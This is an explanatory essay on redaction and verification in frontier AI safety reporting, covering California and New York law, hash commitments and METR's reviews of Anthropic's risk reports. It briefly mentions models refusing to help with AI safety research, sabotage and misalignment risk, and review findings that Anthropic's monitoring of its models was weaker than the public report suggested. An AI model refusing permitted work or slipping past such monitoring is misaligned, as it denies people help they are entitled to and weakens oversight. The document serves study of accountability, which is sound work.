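California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

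The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe the character of each redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, a developer might write that it had removed two paragraphs on prompting techniques as trade secrets. A reader would then know roughly what was missing, but not whether the techniques were effective.

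The duty to explain covers redactions but not details that a developer never included in the published document. Because the act asks for summaries, a developer can omit the number of questions or the human comparison without leaving a visible gap. Unlike a certificate, a safety report has no fixed format, so a reader needs something like STREAM to notice what is missing.

Incident reports get more protection. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain any of these through a public-records request, because the legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to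 an incident.

From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Because there are few large developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, the report may contain little more than a count of incidents.

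Under these rules, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document or for breaking its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said that it required extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The Midas Project could make this claim because OpenAI had published the rule in full.

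### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had two versions. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the original, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. That version would have required developers to send a redacted safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and to keep the full text while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

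Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) dates the amended version to 27 March 2026. That version repeats California's grounds for redaction and its duty to explain redactions almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers now have to keep the unredacted text for only five years, whereas the original act would have required nine years for a model that stayed in use for four.

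The amended act is stricter than California's in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual reports on incidents begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) highlights the broad power the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules. A new office in that department may require developers to report or publish more, for example by sending the office their frameworks.

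Cooley described California and New York as creating a state-led approach in the absence of federal legislation. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. If it does, SB 53 will no longer apply where the federal law overrides it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates the public's version of a report from the regulator's. Its safety chapter is meant for the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office its full model report by the time it puts the model on the market (European Commission, 2025). The company may redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office may accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

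The full report must cover some of a developer's most valuable secrets. The code's examples include research findings that suggest new ways to improve models, designs that use computing power much more efficiently, and any change that makes a model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. The last example is close to the problem Anthropic discussed with METR.

The public gets much less under the code. A company must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safety or security measures, and the publication rule does not require it to explain the removals. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones.

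### Who can contest a trade secret

Hattingh's article, published two weeks before SB 53 became law, covered draft bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, and none included a procedure for challenging a redaction. Hattingh saw two dangers in this.

A genuine trade secret might be essential to understanding a risk. Hattingh imagines a developer inventing a very efficient safety test that any competitor could reproduce once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge the test. Companies might also stretch the definition of a trade secret to hide things for other reasons, since a court usually decides what qualifies only after somebody sues. Hattingh points to broad secrecy claims over fracking chemicals and cigarette ingredients.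 McCaslin and colleagues give the graver example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Hattingh proposed two changes. A developer should not be able to redact a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The developer could still redact the same information on another ground, such as public safety. The state should also be able to contest a redaction, in roughly these steps:

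1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so.

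Neither enacted state law contains either change. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement. The audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, so they might not have settled many arguments about secrecy. The New York draft that Hattingh examined let the attorney general and the homeland security division request the unredacted protocol. The amended act has no such provision, so on this point it is further from what Hattingh wanted than the draft was.

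The attorney general of either state could argue in court that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply with the law. But somebody would first have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary, and the people best placed to know work for the developer. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general. New York's new office might also be able to use its rulemaking power to create a review procedure. Google refused redacted certificates largely because a domain owner had no dependable way to recover a hidden name, but California and New York have allowed redaction without giving readers a dependable way to challenge it.

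Hattingh also warned that weak rules now could make stronger rules harder to pass later. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. Whether forced publication counts as a taking depends partly on whether the company had good reason to expect secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government under a promise of confidentiality, but not data it submitted after the promise ended. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected the ingredients of Philip Morris's cigarettes even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. AI developers can now point to two state laws that protect their trade secrets without a public-interest exception.

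### The developers' case

Developers have a serious argument for broad redaction. They can't undo publication, but they can still reveal a wrongly redacted passage, at least for the five years they have to keep the text. Hattingh agrees that AI companies hold extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons for the law to protect them. The claim that publication would be dangerous is even harder to dismiss for laboratory protocols, where a mistake could kill people. Even STREAM, which calls for fuller reporting, states in its goals that developers should not have to publish proprietary methods or anything that could endanger national security.

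A developer can add that disputes over redaction might make reports worse. Anthropic's safety policy did not require its pilot report, because the company had concluded that Opus 4 was below the capability level that would call for one. If every redaction could lead to a hearing, the company's lawyers might prefer a shorter report with no redactions. SB 53 would allow that, since it requires only summaries. This is a good reason to pair any right to contest redactions with a list of details that every report must contain.

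These arguments are persuasive for laboratory protocols, elicitation methods and training techniques. They do little to justify withholding sample sizes, thresholds or human comparisons, which are harmless and of little value to a competitor. They are also arguments against publication, and are much weaker as reasons not to show a regulator the full text. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers both SB 53 and the EU code. A company that gives the AI Office an unredacted report can't easily claim that its trade secrets would lose their value if California's attorney general read the same report in confidence, though it could fairly object that each additional copy increases the risk of a leak.

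## Entries that publish only a hash

A developer that worries about leaks can log only a commitment, which is a salted hash of a document it keeps private. If the developer later publishes the document and the salt, a matching hash shows that the document existed by the date of the log entry and hasn't changed since.

The match proves nothing else. An evaluation report could still describe a test that never took place, leave out the worst results, or concern a model that the public never used. Until the developer reveals the document, which may never happen, readers can't tell whether the hash stands for an evaluation report or an unrelated document.

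Hash-only entries are most useful when people will argue about the date. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer register its threshold with an outsider before a test. A developer that did not want to do this could instead log a salted hash of the threshold before the test, then reveal the threshold and the salt afterwards.

### The fifteen hashes of April 2026

Anthropic published hashes of this kind on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details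 made some of their claims hard to verify, and offered the hashes as a way to hold the company to account.

The post lists 15 SHA-3-224 hashes, seven for written reports and eight for proofs of concept, which demonstrate an attack. Their subjects include exploits for browsers and operating systems, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and weaknesses in cryptography libraries. Three of the reports seem to have a matching proof of concept, so the hashes represent about 12 findings.

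Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. The figures come from a convention that Anthropic describes in a later update. Researchers publish a new flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix, to give users time to install it.

None of the 15 files is empty, despite a warning in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about their contents and that they "could be empty". Every empty file has the same SHA-3-224 hash, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 values matches it. The values also differ from one another, so there are 15 different documents. The warning still matters because the documents could be nonsense.

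The hashes stop Anthropic from taking credit for a flaw that somebody else discovers later, or from quietly improving an exploit before publishing it. They are much weaker evidence for the post's larger claim, that the model had found thousands of other serious flaws, because a dozen genuine findings are compatible with almost any total. Carlini and colleagues had better evidence for that claim from expert contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. The post also explained a few flaws in full, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, so specialists could examine those the same day without needing a hash.

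### What Anthropic has revealed since

On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, Anthropic still showed all 15 values as hashes, and it is unclear whether it has published any of the documents behind them since. It had probably not missed a deadline by 17 July, because the team had been testing the model for only about a month when the post appeared. Each deadline runs from the day Anthropic reported that flaw. If it had reported every flaw by 7 April, the last deadline fell no later than 20 August, but the post doesn't give the reporting dates, so readers can't tell when a particular document is overdue.

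Some of the flaws themselves are probably public. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a ledger of flaws that its models have found, and the version of 2 November lists three that fit descriptions in the April post:

- **Firecracker**, which runs virtual machines, had a flaw that let software inside one write to the host computer's memory. The post described such a flaw in an unnamed product.
- **FreeBSD**, an operating system, had a flaw that let an ordinary user gain greater control of the machine. The post promised a report and an exploit for another FreeBSD flaw, and its list puts both hashes under this type of attack.
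- **Botan**, a cryptography library, accepted forged website certificates.

The ledger also lists two Linux flaws of the same general type as the Linux exploits in the post, but many bugs would fit that description.

The Botan flaw shows that readers can find a likely match for a hash without being able to verify it. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the hash beginning 05fe117f stood for a report on a certificate bypass that had become public that morning. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives 7 April as the publication date of the Botan flaw. The ledger's page on the flaw, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, contains a full report and a document for readers to hash, but that document was created on 14 May, so it can't be the one that Anthropic hashed in April. Readers can compare the descriptions and conclude that 05fe117f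 was probably the Botan report, but they need the April document to confirm this with the hash.

### Preparing two documents with the same hash

Anthropic says in the post that its method relies on preimage resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a document that produces a given hash. It adds that "for similar reasons" it can't later reveal a different document with the same hash. This conclusion is right for SHA-3-224, but it depends on a stronger property than preimage resistance.

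Preimage resistance protects against someone who starts from a published hash, but a developer could prepare two reports before publishing anything. It could write one saying "pass" and one saying "fail", then keep changing the salt in each to search for a pair with the same hash. If it found one, it could publish the shared hash and later reveal whichever report it preferred. Two documents with the same hash are called a collision, and a hash function is collision resistant if nobody can feasibly find one.

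Collisions are much easier to find than preimages because any matching pair will do. In a group of 23 people, there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but it takes about 253 people for an even chance that one of them shares yours. Similarly, trying documents at random would take about 2^224 attempts to find a preimage for a SHA-3-224 hash, but only about 2^112 to find a collision. Even 2^112 attempts are impractical, since a machine that tried a billion billion documents a second would need more than 160 million years.

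The difference mattered in practice with MD5, an older hash function. In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published an MD5 hash as their prediction of who would win the next US presidential election. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that hash, each naming a different winner. They did this to demonstrate the danger, without breaking MD5's preimage resistance. An AI developer that copied Anthropic's reasoning but used MD5 could likewise prepare several results with the same hash and choose later which one to reveal.

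### Misleading readers with genuine hashes

A dishonest developer can cheat without breaking the hash function. Before a test, it can write two reports, one for a pass and one for a fail, and log a separate hash for each. Afterwards it reveals the report it prefers, which matches its hash and has the correct date, while the other hash stays in the log unexplained. The developer could also run the test five times, log every result and reveal only the best. Anthropic's list of April 2026 is fairly resistant to this trick because each hash has a label and the company promised to reveal every entry, so somebody would probably notice if the lock screen exploit never appeared.

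If a developer hashes a short result without a salt, anyone can recover it by hashing every possible value until one matches. A score out of 33 has only 34 possible values. An exploit that runs to many lines of code is hard to guess even without a salt, but the figures in a safety record are often as short as that score.

A developer might also log the hash of an incident report in May, promise to publish the report when its investigation ends, and never end the investigation. The log can't force it to publish. A developer can also fail to open a commitment by accident, for instance if it loses the salt or if a program saves the file again with different spacing. The ledger guards against the spacing problem by hashing each document with its fields in a set order, no spaces between them and a fixed character encoding, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

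Hashes also don't stop a developer from leaving a test out. If the developer disliked Monday's test result, adjusted the model and logged only Tuesday's test, the log would contain no hash of Monday's test for anyone to ask about.

### Numbered entries and independent dates

Numbering the tests makes several of these tricks visible. Before each test, the developer logs a plan under the next free number. The plan for test 17 might identify the model and the set of questions, and state that the developer will run the test on 3 March and reveal the result by 3 June. Each number gets only one result, so readers would notice a second hash for test 17. They would also notice if the result was still hidden on 4 June, because this deadline, unlike those of April 2026, is a date that any reader can look up.

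In Anthropic's ledger, an edit to a finding's details creates a new entry with a new hash. The old hash stays in place, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawn versions. But if the company withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash, its date and the mark, and can't tell whether someone corrected a typing mistake or discarded an embarrassing result. A safety log could require developers to reveal withdrawn versions too, at least to a regulator. Numbering also doesn't expose private trial runs before the official test, since the developer would never number them.

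The date of an entry should come from someone other than its author. The Botan page gives 28 March as the date of the commitment, but the hashed document has a creation time 47 days later. Anthropic discloses that these dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger first appeared on 22 May. By then the Botan flaw had been public for six weeks, so this hash can't show that Anthropic knew about it before everyone else.

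There is other evidence for the date of the Botan report. The Botan page records that the library's maintainer acknowledged the report on 27 March, and the maintainer could confirm this. A developer's internal safety test usually has no such witness, so the evidence for its date depends much more on the log.

A log run by an independent operator solves most of this problem, because the developer can't backdate an entry without the operator's help. But the entry shows only that the document existed by the time it was logged. A developer could log the hash of a 2024 report today and later present the test as recent. To rule this out, the developer can include something in the document that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's signed root from a certificate log. The finished document must then be newer than the certificate root and older than its own log entry. The test it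 describes might still have taken place in 2024.

### Hashing each field separately

If an entry publishes a single hash for a whole document, readers can check the document against it only if the author reveals the full text. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* concerns a critical flaw in another cryptography library, which let an attacker forge certificates for any website. Anthropic revealed the flaw on 2 June 2026 and published a detailed report of how the forgery works. It withheld the hashed document because that document also mentions flaws that are not yet public, so readers can't check whether it gave the same account.

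The remedy is to hash each field separately, with its own salt. An evaluation entry might contain these hashes:

- hash(salt 1, "score", "19 of 33")
- hash(salt 2, "attempts per question", "10")
- hash(salt 3, "prompts", the full text of the prompts)

The developer hashes each of the three fields with its own salt, combines the hashes in a small Merkle tree and logs the root. Later it can publish the score and its salt, with only the hashes of the other two fields. A reader hashes the score with the salt, rebuilds the root and compares it with the log. The prompts stay hidden, but the developer can no longer change them. Digital driving licences use much the same technique to let holders prove their age without showing their address.

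As with certificates, a shared salt would let anyone who saw one opened value guess the others. The hash must also include the field's name, or the developer could present "10" as the number of attempts in one dispute and as the number of failed questions in another.

Separate hashes would have helped with the wolfSSL document only if the mentions of other flaws were in their own field. If they were scattered through the technical description, Anthropic would still have had to withhold the whole description or hash it paragraph by paragraph. Developers can also abuse the method by revealing only the flattering fields. A log could counter this by requiring every developer to reveal a fixed list of fields, starting with the sample sizes and thresholds that there is no good safety or secrecy reason to hide.

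### Proving that the test took place

Publishing a report's hash doesn't prove that the report is true, so researchers have looked for ways to tie a result to the model and test that produced it without revealing the model or the test.

Paul Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed publishing a benchmark's questions openly but only hashes of the correct answers, because publishing the answers can do harm when the subject is dangerous. An evaluator puts a question to the model, hashes the reply and checks for a match. This works best when there is one short answer with one accepted spelling, because "B. anthracis" and "Bacillus anthracis" produce different hashes. However, short answers are also the easiest to guess. The scheme also gave outsiders no proof that a developer had run the test or reported the score honestly.

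Zero-knowledge proofs, which Eskandarian and colleagues used to report a faulty certificate log, can also prove that a model achieved a stated score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes how. The developer commits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and keeps them private. It then produces a mathematical proof that a model with those weights achieved the score. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the developer or its computers.

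The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed an input correctly. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take more than ten days. The leading models are much larger, and safety tests often involve long tasks rather than single questions.

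Special hardware is faster. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and tried it on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had already published. It uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In outline, such a test works like this:

1. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the questions, both in encrypted form.
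2. The enclave decrypts them and runs the test.
3. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing software.
4. Readers check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so the method suits both hazard claims and secrecy claims. But it relies on the hardware being secure, and an AI developer may have that hardware in its own building. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. A developer with a stolen key could sign any score it wanted. Running the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights there.

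A genuine signature also leaves some older problems unsolved. The developer could run the test ten times in the enclave and publish the best result, so the tests would still need to be numbered. It could also leave the model's refusals on and report a misleadingly low score, or offer the public a different model from the one it tested. In 2026, Audrey Tang proposed that developers publish an identifying hash with every deployed version, which would address the last problem if outsiders could check which version is answering them.

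### When the document can never be public

Hash-only entries work well for software flaws because the author can publish the full entry once users have installed a fix. But a laboratory protocol for a pathogen doesn't become safe after 135 days, and a trade secret may stay valuable for years. If the developer never publishes the document behind the hash, the public learns only that the developer had some document on a certain date.

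The hash can still be useful to someone allowed to read the document in private. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted text of their safety documents for five years. If a state's attorney general asks for that text in the fourth year, the attorney general has only the developer's word that nobody has edited it. A salted hash of the full text, published next to the redacted version on the first day, would let the attorney general check for edits. Publishing the hash would take the developer almost no effort and reveal nothing to a rival, but neither state's law requires it.

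## Redacted reports checked by an outside reviewer

The public can't learn anything from the hash of a document that is never published, but a reviewer outside the company can read the document and report on it. The developer writes a full report and publishes a version with some passages removed. The reviewer reads both and tells the public whether the omissions matter. The STREAM standard gives credit for a similar arrangement in reports on chemical and biological tests.

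Suppose a developer publishes an 80-page report that rates a risk as low, with two paragraphs blacked out. Readers can't tell whether the paragraphs describe a clever training method or a failed test. A reviewer who has read them could write that they contain only training methods and don't affect the conclusion, or that they make the conclusion less convincing. Readers mostly want to know how far to believe the report, and either statement helps them judge that while giving rivals almost nothing. A domain owner would have had little use for such an opinion, because the owner needed the hidden name itself to know which server was at risk.

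But if the developer left the failed test out of the full report too, comparing the two versions will not reveal it. The reviewer has to be able to request information beyond the report and publish the conclusions it draws from the answers. METR, the evaluation organisation that read Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, has reviewed the company's reports several times since October 2025, and the terms of those reviews have changed.

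### Small gaps in the 2025 pilot report

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the pilot report, with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published ten weeks later, lists what else the team read, including a draft by Anthropic's internal reviewers, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence that the model was below one of the company's capability thresholds.

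METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic completed the list, but METR could not publish the answers or say which assumptions it had confirmed. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence, though the method is good because employees who haven't read the official answers can't simply repeat them.

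The public version had relatively small gaps, each marked where it occurred. They concerned how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how far some internal research had got. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on four points:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the published reasons
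- **Balance:** whether the redactions were a reasonable compromise between the company's interests and the public's
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction bore on METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions justified on balance. The hidden text fitted Anthropic's two stated grounds, and in each case METR thought publishing it would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have caused harm. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked all the redactions, which gave readers some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere in the text.

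Only the redactions about differences between models affected METR's conclusions. They included an estimate of how much more "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, had gone into Opus 4. METR recommended a summary, and the final report discloses that Anthropic had shared this estimate with METR, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The estimate itself stayed redacted, and METR could not directly verify it. When METR agreed that the low rating also covered Opus 4.1, it had to trust redacted information from Anthropic, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment.

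METR's follow-up questions probably did more good than the comparison of the full and redacted reports. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The comparison could not have caught this mistake, because it was in Anthropic's own understanding. The published version of METR's review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version.

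### Five passages withheld in March 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. A footnote to each gave the reason, which was intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR read all five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company answered more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the labels with the hidden text. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth passage "public safety and operational security". It concluded that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that the company could have revealed part of one passage with little harm. These corrections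 are small but useful, because readers could see only the labels, and the explanations that SB 53 requires are labels of the same kind.

Anthropic had also told METR things in private that appeared in neither version of the report, which left a larger gap that no label marked. METR did not assess whether the company should have included them. For example, Anthropic said that one of its published experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably scored lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults.

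In other cases METR dropped an objection without being able to say why. For example, METR wanted to know why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR marked the issue as resolved without telling readers the explanation.

METR also found a misleading summary that involved no secrets. The report cited a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The model's public system card showed that five of them had first answered positively and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. An outsider could have found this by reading both documents, but METR had the time and standing to do so and get a reply.

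Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR then published its reviews of both drafts. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the earlier review, which judged the report as METR first received it. Without that review, the public would have seen a fairly favourable opinion of the corrected report without knowing how much correction it had needed.

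METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of "very low but not negligible", and the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. METR said it would have been less confident without evidence that was open to everyone, namely that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Weak evidence with nothing blacked out

Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, began a series of periodic reports on the company's risks as a whole instead of on a single model. Its contents list shows an appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers don't know its subject.

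In May METR reviewed a different section of that report, on the risk that AI systems able to do research by themselves would speed up technical progress dangerously. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions to comment on. Anthropic had again supplied non-public material, and METR again did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

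This section did worse than the ones with redactions. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR (2026) considered too small and badly framed, and had counted a missing response as a negative one. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because of other evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

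If METR had reviewed only the redactions, it would have had nothing to criticise, so judging redactions is not enough to protect readers. The reviewer also has to say whether the published evidence alone supports the conclusion. METR did so in May, in what was probably the most useful sentence of its review.

### A redaction statement for four companies

The same month, METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

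METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a redaction statement that, except where noted, no company had withheld further information that was "important to our conclusions". The statement is informative because it applies a single test to everything the companies removed.

METR explains in a note that its statement covers only redactions of material it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it called subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, so they hid more than the statement alone suggests.

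The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but the public could not have known if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing a draft it disliked. Chrome's logging rule, by contrast, makes omissions noticeable because a certificate that stays out of the logs stops working. METR allowed silent withdrawal because it needed companies to join a pilot, and it may have been right that they would have refused otherwise. A later round could still require the reviewer to name every company that began.

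### The incident missing from the August 2026 report

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. It raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. The AI commentator thezvi (2026) praised the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* for describing several embarrassing failures that it did not have to disclose, but Anthropic removed one incident from the report completely.

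Readers learned that the incident was important from an unusual review that Anthropic printed in the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the review worked. The company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. It asked Claude to check the draft for anything misleading, missing or hidden without good reason. The review took 24 minutes.

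Claude first noted its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one passage was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second concerned a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. The third was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

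An abstracted version would have left out the technical details but might have given the month, the type of model, how staff noticed the problem, how serious they thought it was and what they changed afterwards. The public report omits the whole entry, and thezvi traces it only to an appendix on how Anthropic evaluates its internal monitoring. A redaction this complete is like a certificate log entry that hides even the registrable domain.

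Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. The Next Web reports no specific answer on the third, so the public still doesn't know whether an abstracted version was impossible, or why. Lack of time is a plausible excuse for not rewriting an argument but a poor one for leaving out an incident, because the company could have published a paragraph about it later.

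Claude's praise deserves little weight, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote the question and decided whether to print the answer. Its criticism deserves more, since the company had an obvious motive to leave it out. Claude could also search the company's own records for things the report omitted, whereas METR in 2025 had to ask employees and wait for a reply. Claude's search revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating, which the public could not have learned from a list of redactions. But the search lasted 24 minutes, and no outsider could check whether it had found the worst omissions.

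According to thezvi, Anthropic described the failures it disclosed as only a representative sample. thezvi found the report moderately reassuring, as long as the company had not silently left out the worst failures. If the sample was representative, one missing incident would change little. Claude's opinion that the missing incident was unusually informative is some evidence that the sample was not entirely representative.

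### When the omissions began to matter

METR reported on the same section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight. They based their review only on the internal version of the August report, while the public had the redacted version.

The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also said that examples in the internal version, which the public could not read, made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

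In the two earlier reviews of redacted text, METR had found that the hidden passages either didn't matter or supported the company's case. But in October Jurkovic and colleagues told readers that the public version gave too favourable an impression of one safeguard. They didn't describe the examples, so somebody looking for a way around the monitoring learned very little. Readers could still act on the warning by putting a little less trust in any argument that depended on the monitoring. This is the best evidence so far that an outside reviewer can be worth having, because even a careful reader of the public report couldn't have found the problem.

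The warning could have been more precise if Anthropic had agreed to let METR say how many examples there were and which of the report's numbered claims they weakened. Neither fact would have shown anyone how to exploit the examples.

In November METR published a second review of the August report, this time of its section on automated research, as part of a much deeper investigation. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

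METR published its main findings on research speed alongside this review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

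The public therefore got a number and an opinion about its cause, but little of the evidence for either. In 2025 Anthropic could remove commercial details without touching much of the safety argument. By late 2026 that was harder, because the best evidence that AI was speeding up research would presumably also show how Anthropic had done it. Anthropic has serious commercial and safety reasons to withhold that evidence, since a rival that learned to move faster would add to the danger METR was measuring. But withholding it means readers will have to rely most heavily on reviewers to judge whether AI is speeding up research, which is also where readers are least able to check the reviewers' work.

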